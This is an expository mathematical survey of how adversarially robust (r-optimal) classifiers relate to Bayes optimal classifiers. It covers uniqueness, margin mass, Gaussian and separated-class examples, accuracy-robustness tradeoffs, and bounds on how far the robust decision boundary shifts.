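One of Frank's examples has a narrow cluster of minus data inside a wider region of plus data. Minus has density 1/5 from −1/4 to 1/4, for a total probability of 0.1, and plus has density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. For r between 1/8 and 1/4, predicting plus everywhere is optimal, with an astuteness of 0.9. The labels between −1/4 + r and 1/4 − r don't affect astuteness. Predicting minus there leaves the plus data robustly classified because it is too far away, and the interval is too narrow for more than a negligible share of the minus data to be robustly classified. The r-optimal classifier is therefore unique up to degeneracy, although the equivalent classifiers differ in ordinary accuracy.

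Predicting minus throughout that middle interval raises accuracy by (1 − 4r)/10, for example from 0.9 to 0.95 at r = 1/8. Frank gives the gain as 2(1 − 4r)/5, or 0.2 at the same radius. The gain can't be that large, because the minus class has a total probability of only 0.1.

Uniqueness up to degeneracy can also fail. In another of Frank's examples, inputs are uniform from −1 to 1, and the probability of the plus label is 1/4 for inputs up to 0 and 3/4 for inputs above 0. The Bayes optimal classifier switches at 0 and is unique on the data. But for r up to 1/3, a classifier that switches anywhere between −r and r is r-optimal, with an astuteness of ¾(1 − r). Moving the switch to the right within this range makes more minus predictions robust and fewer plus predictions robust, and the effects on astuteness cancel. These classifiers aren't equivalent up to degeneracy, because labelling the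 inputs between two switching points in a fine alternating pattern would lower astuteness.

The radii at which uniqueness fails depend on the distribution. For two equally likely normal distributions with the same variance, Frank finds a unique r-optimal classifier, which switches halfway between the means, as long as r is less than half the distance between them. At that radius and above, both constant classifiers are optimal. In a different example, where the density of the plus class falls linearly and that of the minus class rises, uniqueness fails at just one radius, about 0.22. A classifier that switches once is best below that radius, and a constant one is best above it.

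When several classifiers are r-optimal, Frank suggests choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy, which reduces the accuracy given up for robustness. In the uniform example with r = 0.3, all the optimal switching points give an astuteness of 0.525. Switching at 0 also keeps the Bayes accuracy of 0.75, while switching at 0.3 lowers accuracy to 0.675.

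## When is the Bayes optimal classifier also the most robust one?

On the three-point line, some Bayes optimal classifier is r-optimal at every radius r below 1, but none is r-optimal when r is 1 or more. Whether a classifier can be both Bayes optimal and r-optimal depends mainly on how much probability lies within r of the Bayes classifier's decision boundary.

### Classes that lie far apart

A Bayes optimal classifier can also be the most robust one when the distribution is r-separated, meaning that its classes lie more than 2r apart. The Bayes rule determines the labels only where the data lie, so every other input can take the label of the nearest class. If an adversary moves a plus example by at most r, the altered input is still within r of the plus class and more than r from the minus class, so it keeps the label plus. The same holds for minus examples, so this classifier has an astuteness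 of 1. The choice of labels outside the data matters as much as the separation, because a Bayes optimal classifier could still be fragile if it gave the wrong label to inputs just outside a class.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove this with a score,

s(x) = (distance from x to the minus class − distance from x to the plus class) / 2r.

The score is at least 1 on plus data and at most −1 on minus data. Moving an input by r changes the score by at most 1, so the score cannot change sign. The paper allows classes to be exactly 2r apart, in which case the score can be tied at a midpoint between them.

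Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets to find out whether real images satisfy the condition. The distance between two images is the largest difference between their corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual radius r | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|
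| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds 2r once a handful of duplicate or very noisy images are excluded from the last two datasets. These distances are between sampled images, however, while the condition applies to the whole distribution. The paper acknowledges this but argues that close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

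In high dimensions, large distances between samples with different labels are weak evidence that the classes are separated. Suppose inputs are uniform on a cube with 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, and the label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. The two classes touch, and at r = 0.031 about 6% of inputs lie within r of the boundary. But in a sample of 50,000 inputs, even the closest pair with different labels almost certainly differs by more than 0.9 in some coordinate. Image classes may well be separate, since images have far more structure than random points in a cube, but distances between samples can't establish it.

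### When little probability lies near the boundary

Few distributions are exactly r-separated, so Chowdhury and Urner ask what happens when a small amount of probability lies near the boundary. They take the canonical Bayes classifier, which copies the label of the nearest support point outside the support. Let e be its margin mass at radius r. Then

Bayes error ≤ lowest robust risk ≤ robust risk of the Bayes classifier ≤ Bayes error + e.

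The first inequality holds because a classifier's robust risk is always at least its ordinary error, and the second holds by definition. The third is the earlier result that robust risk is at most error plus margin mass.

All four quantities therefore lie in an interval of length e, so the Bayes classifier's robust risk is within e of the lowest possible. The ordinary error of an r-optimal classifier also lies in this interval, because it is at least the Bayes error and at most the lowest robust risk. Its accuracy is therefore within e of the best possible. If the labels are deterministic, the Bayes error is 0 and the r-optimal classifier's error is the probability that it disagrees with the Bayes classifier, so the two disagree on at most a fraction e of the data.

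Neither bound can be improved much in general. In one example, the data point is at 0 with label minus with probability 0.01, and at 1 with label plus with probability 0.99, and the attack radius is r = 0.6. The canonical Bayes classifier switches at 0.5, so an attack can make it misclassify both points, and its margin mass and robust risk are both 1. Predicting plus everywhere has a robust risk of 0.01, which is 0.99 lower.

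An example for the accuracy bound has a minus point at 0 with probability 0.1, plus points at 0.1 with probability 0.01 and at 1.5 with probability 0.89, and r = 1. The canonical classifier switches at 0.05, so its margin mass is 0.11. A classifier that is robust at the minus point cannot be robust at either plus point. The r-optimal classifier therefore misclassifies the minus point, which lowers its accuracy by 0.1.

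Chowdhury and Urner also show that the lowest robust risk equals the Bayes error if and only if some Bayes optimal classifier has a margin mass of 0. If the margin mass is 0, the interval above shrinks to a point. Conversely, a Bayes optimal classifier is wrong at most half the time at any input, but it always fails under attack at inputs within r of its boundary, so its robust risk exceeds the Bayes error by at least half its margin mass. Any other classifier exceeds the Bayes error even without an attack. The condition doesn't require deterministic labels. Two distant clusters with 30% of the labels flipped at random satisfy it, although no classifier has an astuteness above 0.7 there.

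### Large disagreements behind small differences in risk

When labels are noisy, two classifiers can have similar risks and still make very different predictions. In an example from Chowdhury and Urner, inputs are uniform on two side-by-side rectangles, each 2 units tall. The label plus has probability 0.55 in the upper halves and 0.45 in the lower halves. The Bayes classifier switches its prediction at mid-height, and its margin mass at radius r is r.

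At r = 0.095, the Bayes classifier is robust on 90.5% of inputs and right on 55% of those, so its astuteness is 0.498. A classifier that predicts minus throughout the left rectangle and plus throughout the right one is robust everywhere and right half the time, so its astuteness is 0.5. This classifier is r-optimal, and it disagrees with the Bayes classifier on half of all inputs. Its accuracy is only 0.05 lower than the Bayes classifier's because the labels are nearly random, so each disagreement only slightly reduces the chance of being right.

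The published statement of this result is too strong. It gives the margin mass as r/2 and extends the disagreement to every radius where the margin mass is at most 0.1. But the Bayes classifier is r-optimal up to about r = 0.091, so the example works only for r between about 0.091 and 0.1.

Label noise loosens the limit on how often an r-optimal classifier can disagree with the Bayes classifier. The accuracy it loses relative to the Bayes classifier is the integral of |2η(x) − 1| over the inputs where the two disagree, and the theorem limits this loss to e. If |2η(x) − 1| is at least c everywhere, the classifiers disagree on at most a fraction e/c of the data. This limit is e for deterministic labels, where c = 1, and 10e for the rectangles, where c = 0.1.

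Chowdhury and Urner also warn about the choice of radius, and this warning applies even to separable data with deterministic labels. Suppose only two inputs occur, equally often, a distance D apart and with opposite labels. When the radius r is below D/2, the canonical Bayes classifier has an astuteness of 1. Just above D/2, its margin mass jumps from 0 to 1 and its astuteness drops to 0. A constant classifier, which mislabels half the data, then has an astuteness of 1/2, the best possible.

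As with A and B on the three-point line, disagreement is possible from r = D/2 but isn't inevitable until r = D. When r ≥ D, a training method that converges to the best robust risk can't also converge to the best accuracy, however much data it receives.

The margin mass can also be 1 because the best label changes too often, as in the oscillating example from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, where the Bayes classifier has an astuteness of 0 and a constant classifier 1/2. Inputs there are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Their printed formula for the probability of plus takes values outside the range from 0 to 1, but halving the sine term corrects it:

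η(x) = 1/2 + (1/2) sin(4πx/r).

The wave repeats every r/2. When 2/r is a whole number, the interval contains only complete waves, and the Bayes classifier has an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/π, or about 82%, compared with 1/2 for the constant classifier.

No classifier has a higher astuteness than the constant one. Switching labels once creates a band 2r wide in which no point is classified robustly. This lowers astuteness by about r, and choosing the best places for the band to start and end recovers less than a fifth of that loss. The conflict depends on the radius, however. Against an adversary with radius r/100, the same Bayes classifier has a margin mass of only about 8%, so by the theorem its astuteness is within 8 percentage points of the best possible.

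### Two normal distributions

Normal distributions overlap everywhere, so they are never r-separated, but the two classifiers can still agree. Let the inputs of the two classes be normal with means m and −m and variance 1. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, show that for r below m an r-optimal classifier predicts plus above a single threshold, as the Bayes classifier does. If a fraction π of the examples are plus and q = ln((1 − π)/π), then

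Bayes threshold = q / 2m, and r-optimal threshold = q / 2(m − r).

A classifier with threshold t labels a plus example correctly under the worst perturbation if x − r > t, and a minus example if x + r < t. This is equivalent to moving both class means towards zero by r and classifying without an adversary. The second formula is therefore the first with m − r in place of m.

Dobriban and colleagues use a geometric property of the normal distribution to show that no other kind of classifier does better than a threshold classifier. Among all regions with a given probability, a half-line gains the least probability when it grows by r in every direction. Starting from any classifier, they replace its minus region with a half-line of the same probability under the plus class, and its plus region with a half-line of the same probability under the minus class. Neither change makes an attack more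 likely to succeed. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma on optimal tests, the two half-lines together cover the whole line. Trimming any overlap leaves a threshold classifier whose accuracy and astuteness are both at least as high as the original's. In more dimensions, with Euclidean distance, the same argument applies along the line through the two means.

When the classes are equally common, q = 0 and both thresholds are 0 for every r below m, which agrees with Frank's result. The Bayes classifier is then r-optimal, even though its margin mass is positive and its astuteness is below its accuracy. So the margin mass must be zero for the lowest robust risk to equal the Bayes error, but it need not be zero for one classifier to minimize both standard and robust risk.

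Unequal classes break the agreement. With m = 2, r = 1 and 20% plus examples, the threshold doubles.

| | Bayes classifier | r-optimal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Astuteness | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| Astuteness on plus examples | 74.3% | 62.1% |
| Astuteness on minus examples | 91.1% | 95.5% |

The boundary moves away from the minus class because that class is more common, so successful attacks on it reduce astuteness more. The gain in overall astuteness comes entirely from minus examples, and the rarer plus examples become considerably easier to attack. The margin mass of the Bayes classifier is 12.1%, so the general theorem limits the gaps to at most 12.1 points, but the actual gaps are about 1 point in astuteness and half a point in accuracy.

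The accuracy of the Bayes classifier rises as one class becomes more common, here from 97.7% when the classes are equally common to 98.3% when the plus class makes up 20% of the data. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, prove that the accuracy of the r-optimal classifier can fall instead. In one dimension, this happens near equal class frequencies when r is more than m/2. At r = 1.5, for example, the same change in class frequencies lowers the r-optimal classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to 94.6%.

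Equal class frequencies no longer guarantee that the Bayes and r-optimal classifiers agree when the adversary can change every coordinate by up to r. Suppose two independent coordinates have means 2 and 0.5 for plus, −2 and −0.5 for minus, and variance 1. At r = 0.5, the adversary can erase the class difference in the second coordinate, so the r-optimal classifier ignores it. Its accuracy is 97.7% and its astuteness 93.3%, compared with 98.0% and 92.7% for the Bayes classifier, which uses both coordinates. For independent coordinates, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that the classifiers agree only if the class means differ by the same absolute amount in every coordinate where they differ at all, a symmetry they consider implausible in practice. They also show that with equal class frequencies, the r-optimal classifier is less accurate than the Bayes classifier by at most order r² for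 small r.

A third class can produce a much larger conflict. Dobriban and colleagues consider three normal distributions along a line, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the examples. If the means are −2, 0 and 2 and r = 0.8, the Bayes classifier has an accuracy of 79% and an astuteness of 46%. Never predicting the middle class lowers accuracy to 68% but raises astuteness to 62%, because it leaves one boundary instead of two.

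### Is robustness at odds with accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that the conflict can be severe and persist even with unlimited data. In its example, the labels plus and minus are equally likely, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature is 1 or −1 and matches the label's sign 95% of the time. Each weak feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of k for plus and −k for minus, where k is small.

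Let d = 10,000 and k = 0.03. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sign of the weak features' average is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can change every feature by 2k = 0.06 can shift all the weak features to the distribution of the opposite label, and the sign of the average is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The adversary cannot flip the strong feature with so small a change, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy and 95% astuteness.

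The theorem in the paper says that a classifier with an error of δ has an astuteness of at most 19δ, where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. After the attack, a plus example with a correct strong feature looks the same as an unaltered minus example with an incorrect one. The classifier can't distinguish them, and the first kind is 19 times as common. Each percentage point of error on the second kind therefore allows at most 19 points of success on the first. On the remaining examples, each point of error allows fewer points of success. An accuracy of 99% thus limits astuteness to 19%, and an accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

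This limit applies to every classifier, including the Bayes optimal one. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes it as a result about linear classifiers, but the proof by Tsipras and colleagues does not assume linearity. The same 2026 paper shows that, for suitably smooth distributions, unrestricted r-optimal classifiers approach the Bayes classifier as r shrinks. The two results are compatible because Tsipras and colleagues fix r at twice the shift in each weak feature, which is tiny compared with the strong feature but large enough to reverse all the weak ones.

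*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) offers a different explanation for why accuracy and robustness conflict in practice. Nakkiran assumes that robust and accurate classifiers exist for tasks such as image recognition, because people appear to be both, and asks whether the available classifiers are too simple. In his first example, each of n features is 1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51, and the adversary can change each feature by up to 1/2.

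A linear classifier that adds up the features is almost always right when n is large. With n = 100,000, the sum is typically about 2,000 in the right direction, but the adversary can move it by 50,000. A linear classifier that reads only one feature resists the attack but is right only 51% of the time. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has a robust risk above some fixed positive level, however large n is. But rounding each feature to 1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack, so the rounding classifier's astuteness equals its accuracy. This classifier is also Bayes optimal and has a margin mass of 0, so accuracy and astuteness conflict on this distribution only when the classifier must be linear and therefore can't round.

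Rounding adds little complexity, but a second example shows that robustness can require much more. The input contains a string of n bits and a number that reveals the label, which is a function of the bits that takes time exponential in n to compute. A classifier can achieve perfect accuracy by reading the number, but the adversary can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute the label from the bits. If r is below 1/2, the classes are r-separated, so the nearest-class classifier has an astuteness of 1. Separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but that classifier may take too long to run.

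These examples don't refute the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, since they use different distributions. The papers disagree about which example resembles real data. Nakkiran cites human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than trained models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Human performance therefore shows that good robust classifiers exist, but not that they can match the accuracy of the best fragile ones.

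### Conflicts that come from too little data

A training method can also produce a fragile classifier when the distribution and the available classifiers allow a robust one. Suppose an input has 10,000 independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 and a mean of 1 for the plus class or −1 for the minus class. The classes are equally common, and the adversary can change every feature by up to 0.5. The classifier that predicts the sign of the features' sum is both Bayes optimal and r-optimal, and its accuracy and astuteness are practically 1.

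Suppose a learner has to estimate the weights for this sum by averaging training examples, after flipping the sign of those labelled −1. With one example, the weights are mostly noise. The classifier's accuracy is still above 99.9%, because the noise largely cancels across 10,000 features, but its astuteness is below 0.1%, because the adversary can exploit every wrong weight at once. With ten examples, astuteness typically exceeds 99%. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) analyses this kind of normal model and derives matching upper and lower bounds on how the number of examples affects robust classification.

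It is hard to tell from a trained network alone which of these causes is responsible. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues obtained 92.2% accuracy with standard training and 79.6% with training against attacks at r = 8/255 (about 0.031). When they varied the amount of training data, they found that training against attacks improved accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, but that the robust models became less accurate than the standard ones as data increased. That pattern fits a conflict in the distribution, but it would also appear if robust training needed far more data than any of these datasets contain.

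Yang and colleagues favour the second reading. They measured the distances between classes and also constructed networks that are both accurate and robust on some of the same datasets, so limited network capacity does not explain the difficulty on those datasets. They blame the training methods, which generalize poorly to test data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also attributes the difficulty to generalization, and stresses the amount of training data. The evidence against a conflict in the distribution is less secure, because it rests on distances between sampled images, which can be large even when the classes touch.

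## How far does the robust boundary move from the Bayes boundary?

In the example of two normal distributions with unequal class frequencies, the Bayes optimal classifier switched at 0.35 and the r-optimal one at 0.69. In general, the distance between the two boundaries depends on r, on how the class densities change near the Bayes boundary, and on whether that boundary is flat, is curved or has corners.

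### A boundary on a line

Let ρ₊(x) be the density of plus examples at x, weighted by how common the plus class is, and let ρ₋(x) be the same for the minus class. Their sum is the density of inputs. The Bayes optimal classifier predicts plus where ρ₊ exceeds ρ₋, so for continuous densities its boundary lies where the two are equal.

Take a classifier that predicts minus below t and plus above it. The adversary defeats every plus example below t + r and every minus example above t − r. Moving the boundary to the right by a tiny distance δ therefore loses ρ₊(t + r)δ of the plus examples and saves ρ₋(t − r)δ of the minus examples. At the best t these amounts are equal:

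ρ₊(t + r) = ρ₋(t − r).

At r = 0, this condition is the Bayes condition. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the worst position for a boundary can also satisfy it, and a constant classifier may do better than every switching point. It can also hold at many points. In Frank's example with uniform inputs, it holds for every t between −r and r, so all those switching points have the same robust accuracy.

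For small r, both densities are nearly straight lines around the Bayes boundary t₀. Let their slopes there be a₊ and a₋, and let the best boundary be at t₀ + s. The densities are equal at t₀, so the condition becomes a₊(s + r) = a₋(s − r), and

s = −r (a₊ + a₋) / (a₊ − a₋).

The numerator contains the slope of the total density. The denominator is the rate at which the plus density rises relative to the minus density at t₀, which is positive because the plus class is on the right. The boundary therefore moves towards sparser data by a distance proportional to r. It moves farther when the two densities cross at a shallow angle, and hardly at all when the total density is flat at t₀.

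For the two normal distributions with means 2 and −2 and 20% plus examples, the formula predicts a shift of 0.017 at r = 0.1, close to the true shift of 0.018. At r = 1 it predicts 0.17, about half the true shift of 0.35.

### Curved boundaries

In more than one dimension, curvature also moves the boundary. Suppose the plus region is a disc of radius R. The adversary defeats plus examples less than r inside its edge and minus examples less than r outside it. Enlarging the disc slightly saves plus examples along a circle of radius R − r and loses minus examples along a circle of radius R + r. The outer circle is longer, so the best disc satisfies

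(R − r) × (ρ₊ on the inner circle) = (R + r) × (ρ₋ on the outer circle).

Even if the total density is flat, the disc must shrink until the plus density on the inner circle is high enough to make up for that circle's shorter length. Morris and colleagues use a general form of this condition, which they credit to García Trillos and Murray. It has one such pair of factors for each direction in which the boundary curves.

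### Robust risk as a penalty on boundary length

The preference for short boundaries in sparse regions follows from a way of writing robust risk due to Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*. For any classifier,

robust risk = ordinary error + r × Per_r,

where r × Per_r is the boundary error from Zhang and colleagues' split, the probability that an example is correctly classified but lies within r of the decision boundary. Bungert and colleagues add the observation that Per_r behaves like a perimeter.

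To see why, take a short piece of boundary of length ℓ in the plane. The correctly classified examples within r of it are minus examples on one side and plus examples on the other. If the densities are continuous and r is small, these examples have probability about rℓρ₋ and rℓρ₊. Adding these and dividing by r gives ℓ(ρ₊ + ρ₋), the length of the piece multiplied by the density of inputs there. On a line, the boundary is a set of points where the classifier switches class, and the weighted length is the sum of the input densities at those points.

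For small r, robust risk is therefore approximately the ordinary error plus r times the weighted length of the boundary. The margin mass is about twice this added term because it includes both correct and incorrect examples on both sides.

*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) shows that the weight can be smaller where the densities jump. In one example, the classes meet at 0 and each has density 1 on its own side. A boundary at 0 has correctly classified points within r on both sides, so Per_r is 2. Moving the boundary slightly more than r into either class leaves correctly classified points within r on only one side, so Per_r falls to 1. That move barely reduces accuracy when r is tiny, so the limiting weight at 0 is 1. If the classifier swaps the two labels, Per_r is 0, because the adversary has no correct predictions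 to overturn.

Like ordinary length, Per_r has the property that, for any two plus regions, the perimeters of their union and intersection add up to at most the sum of the two original perimeters. The ordinary errors of the union and intersection add up to exactly the sum of the original errors. If both original classifiers are r-optimal, the union and intersection must be r-optimal too, since neither can have a lower robust risk than the optimum. This is one reason why the r-optimal classifiers include one with a largest plus region and one with a smallest, in a suitable technical sense.

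### Which Bayes classifier a small radius selects

Several classifiers are Bayes optimal when ρ₊ and ρ₋ are equal throughout a region, because predictions there do not affect accuracy. Suppose inputs below 0 are always minus, inputs above 1 are always plus, and inputs in between are equally likely to be either. A classifier that switches from minus to plus at any point between 0 and 1 is Bayes optimal, and so is one that alternates between the two labels in any pattern there.

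These classifiers differ in robust risk because each switch adds about r times the input density where it occurs. A switch adds about 0.5r where the density is 0.5, and about 0.1r where it is 0.1. If the density is lowest somewhere between 0 and 1, the best classifier for small r therefore switches once, near that point.

The same reasoning applies in any dimension. An r-optimal classifier has at least as much ordinary error as the Bayes optimal classifier with the shortest weighted boundary, but no more robust risk, so its Per_r cannot be larger. Its excess error is at most r times the Bayes optimal classifier's Per_r, and this bound vanishes as r shrinks. Any limit of r-optimal classifiers should therefore be a Bayes optimal classifier with the shortest weighted boundary.

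Bungert and Stinson make this argument rigorous for bounded densities under mild regularity conditions. They also require the input density to be positive throughout the region considered. This excludes distributions with an empty gap between the classes, where the limiting weight is zero and short boundaries have no advantage.

### Bounds on the distance

Bungert and Stinson measure the disagreement between two classifiers by volume, which can be tiny even when a thin spike of one classifier's plus region extends far into the other's minus region. The Hausdorff distance between the two plus regions is stricter. It is the largest distance from a point in either region to the other region. A spike of length 1 and width 0.001 has an area of only 0.001, but it can produce a Hausdorff distance of about 1.

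Morris and Murray (2024) prove in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* that the Hausdorff distance between the plus regions of the r-optimal and Bayes classifiers tends to zero as r shrinks. This holds within any bounded region when the densities are continuous and bounded and the Bayes classifier is essentially unique. If it is not unique, the r-optimal boundary ends up between the boundaries of the Bayes classifiers with the smallest and largest plus regions.

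Morris and Murray obtain a rate by adding a condition called non-degeneracy, which requires the difference ρ₊ − ρ₋ to change at a definite rate across the Bayes boundary. The distance is then at most of order r^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of dimensions.

Morris and Murray's proof starts from a ball in which minus is clearly more likely than plus. An r-optimal classifier can predict plus in only a small part of this ball, and the proof improves this estimate by a factor of order r each time it moves to a smaller ball. After d steps, the inputs within r of a plus prediction have a volume of order at most r^(d+1). But the ball of radius r around a single plus prediction has a volume of order r^d. This is a contradiction for small enough r, so the smallest ball contains no plus predictions. Each step also introduces a factor that grows near the Bayes boundary, where the advantage of minus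 is small. These factors make the rate slow in high dimensions. Morris and Murray attributed the slow rate to crude volume estimates and expected the true order to be r.

In October 2026, Morris and colleagues proved this for smooth boundaries, and proved a weaker bound for boundaries with corners. Under Euclidean distance, the Hausdorff distance is at most of order r if the direction of the Bayes boundary changes at a limited rate, as on a circle. It is at most of order √r if the boundary is only Lipschitz, which allows corners but not infinitely sharp spikes. The table omits the constants that multiply these bounds and uses 3,072 dimensions, the number in a CIFAR-10 image.

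| Radius r | 2024 bound, d = 2 | 2024 bound, d = 3,072 | 2026 bound, corners | 2026 bound, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The exponents in the 2026 bounds do not depend on the dimension d, but the constants do. For smooth boundaries, the constant is proportional to d when the other properties of the densities stay fixed.

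The result holds for any norm, and the norm determines which shapes count as smooth. When distance is the largest change in any coordinate, the adversary's ball is a box, and a plus region with the same shape satisfies the stronger bound despite its corners.

The non-degeneracy condition in the 2026 paper requires the advantage of the more probable class to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. The densities must also be continuous everywhere, Lipschitz near the boundary, and never both zero at the same point. An r-separated distribution violates the last requirement, and so would images that occupy only a thin surface in pixel space.

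The one-dimensional condition shows why the advantage must grow fast enough to keep the boundary's shift comparable to r. To first order, the advantage of one class over the other at the new boundary must equal r times the slope of the total density. If the advantage grows with the cube of the distance from the Bayes boundary, the boundary has to move by an amount of order r^(1/3). At r = 0.001, this is of order 0.1, a hundred times the radius.

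### Why corners move farther

Suppose the plus region of an r-optimal classifier extends a distance D beyond the Bayes plus region. The 2026 proof tests this classifier by taking a ball of radius R near the farthest point, where minus is more probable, and changing the prediction to minus everywhere within R + r of the ball's centre. The adversary then cannot cause errors on minus examples inside the original ball. The plus examples that stop being robust all lie within R + 2r of the centre.

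The larger ball has (1 + 2r/R)^d times the volume of the smaller one, or about 1 + 2dr/R times when r is small. Relabelling therefore lowers the robust risk if the advantage of minus in the ball exceeds an amount of order r + dr/R. No relabelling can lower the robust risk of an r-optimal classifier, so the advantage cannot be that large. By non-degeneracy, the advantage is at least of order D, so this upper bound also limits D.

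At a corner, the ball must be small to stay on the minus side, so the proof takes R = D/2. The limit becomes D ≤ constant × r/D, so D is at most of order √r. Along a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed size fits if it is centred farther out, so that it only just reaches the overextended part. The limit then becomes D ≤ constant × r.

Two approximate examples in the paper suggest that neither order can be improved. Both set the density difference equal to the distance from the Bayes boundary and add a penalty of r per unit of boundary length. If the Bayes plus region is a disc of radius 1, shrinking its radius by s reduces accuracy by about πs² and the boundary penalty by 2πrs, so the best shrinkage is about r. The shrinkage and the remaining radius are mixed up in the paper's printed formula, but correcting this gives the same order.

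At a right-angled corner, replacing the tip with an arc of radius R shortens the boundary by (2 − π/2)R, or about 0.43R, and lowers accuracy by about 0.019R³. The best arc therefore has a radius of about 2.7√r, which moves the tip back by about 1.1√r. At r = 0.01, the tip moves by 0.11, while the edge of the disc moves by 0.01.

### Finite data

The bounds so far assume the distribution is known. Morris and colleagues also study the classifier with the lowest robust risk on a random sample of n examples. That classifier labels only the sampled inputs, and the adversary can move an input only to another sampled input within r.

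The sample must therefore fill the space densely enough for the adversary to have real choices. In more than two dimensions, the relevant spacing is

h = (log n / n)^(1/d).

The bound of order √r holds with high probability if h is less than a constant times r^(3/2). The bound of order r requires h to be less than a constant times r^(2+κ), where κ can be any positive number. The paper also assumes that both classes have densities above some positive level throughout a bounded region, so both labels are possible at every point in it.

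Up to constants and logarithms, these conditions require n to be at least r^(−3d/2) or r^(−(2+κ)d). With r = 0.1 and ten dimensions, the first is 10¹⁵ examples and the second is more than 10²⁰. These sample sizes are sufficient for the proof, but the paper does not show that they are necessary. It suggests that about log(1/r)/r^d examples might be enough, which is still more than 10¹⁰ here.

Image datasets are much less dense than this. The differently labelled CIFAR-10 images that Yang and colleagues compared all lie much farther apart than the usual perturbation radius, so an adversary who could only move between sampled images would never reach one with a different label. Against this adversary, a classifier that copied the sample labels would have zero robust risk on the sample, but we would learn nothing from this about the boundary between the samples.

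### From distance to lost accuracy

The Hausdorff bounds concern the position of the boundary, but a short derivation, which is not from these papers, converts distance into accuracy. Where the r-optimal and Bayes classifiers disagree, each input costs accuracy in proportion to |ρ₊ − ρ₋|. Suppose this difference is g times the distance from the Bayes boundary. If the boundary moves by w, the accuracy lost per unit of boundary length is the integral of gu from u = 0 to u = w, which is

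½ g w².

The lost accuracy is quadratic because the first inputs to change label are nearly equally likely to belong to either class. When w is of order r, the lost accuracy is of order r². A corner in the plane moves by order √r, but only over an area of order r, so the lost accuracy there is of order r^(3/2).

For the two normal distributions with r = 1, g is 0.081 and the boundary moves by 0.35, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.49 percentage points. The actual loss is 0.46 points.

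The gain in astuteness from moving a smooth boundary is also of order r², because robust risk is nearly flat around its minimum. The penalty is of order r, so for small radii the adversary does almost as much damage to the r-optimal classifier as to the Bayes optimal one. In the same example at r = 0.1, attacks lower the Bayes classifier's accuracy by about 0.45 points, and moving to the r-optimal boundary recovers less than 0.002 points.

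### Small radii and the radii used in practice

The 2026 theorem formally covers every r up to 1, but its proof gives an informative bound only below some smaller radius that depends on the distribution. Above that radius, the constant in the proof is so large that the bound exceeds the diameter of the region considered, so any two classifiers whose plus regions both meet that region would satisfy it.

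One step of the proof requires the radius r to be at most z/(16d), where z < 1 is the width of the zone in which non-degeneracy applies. In 3,072 dimensions, r must therefore be below about 0.00002. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031 is more than 1,500 times as large, so the theorem gives no useful limit on how far the boundary moves at that radius. The boundary may still move only a little, because the proof may require a smaller radius than necessary.

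In high dimensions, even a tiny perturbation radius r can have a large effect. If the plus region is a ball of radius R in 3,072 dimensions, with Euclidean distance and r = R/1,000, the optimality condition compares surface areas, which scale with the 3,071st power of the radius. The plus density just inside the boundary must then be about 465 times the minus density just outside it, whereas the two densities are equal at the Bayes boundary.

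At larger radii, the boundary can also jump instead of shifting gradually. It jumps in Chowdhury and Urner's example with two rectangles, where the 2026 theorem does not apply because the densities are discontinuous. The boundary can also jump when the densities are smooth. For two equally common, normally distributed classes, a constant classifier replaces the midpoint boundary once r exceeds half the distance between the means.

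## What goes wrong when every input gets the same radius?

A radius is large or small relative to the distance between classes, which usually varies within a dataset. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri illustrate this with three clusters. Two have opposite labels and lie close together, while the third is far from any data with the opposite label. A large radius makes the balls around the close clusters overlap, so no classifier can be correct and robust in both, and the best one may have to mislabel real examples. A small radius avoids the overlap, but then the objective doesn't reward protecting the isolated cluster against larger changes.

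On the three-point line, with A (minus) at 0, B (plus) at 1 and C (plus) at 9, the classifier that switches from minus to plus at 0.5 has a robustness radius of 8.5 at C. A second classifier, which predicts plus only within 0.4 of B or C, has a radius of 0.4 at both points. Both classifiers have an astuteness of 1 at r = 0.4, so maximising astuteness at that radius could produce either. But if the adversary's budget rises to 0.41, the second fails at B and C and its astuteness drops to 0.2, while the first still has an astuteness of 1.

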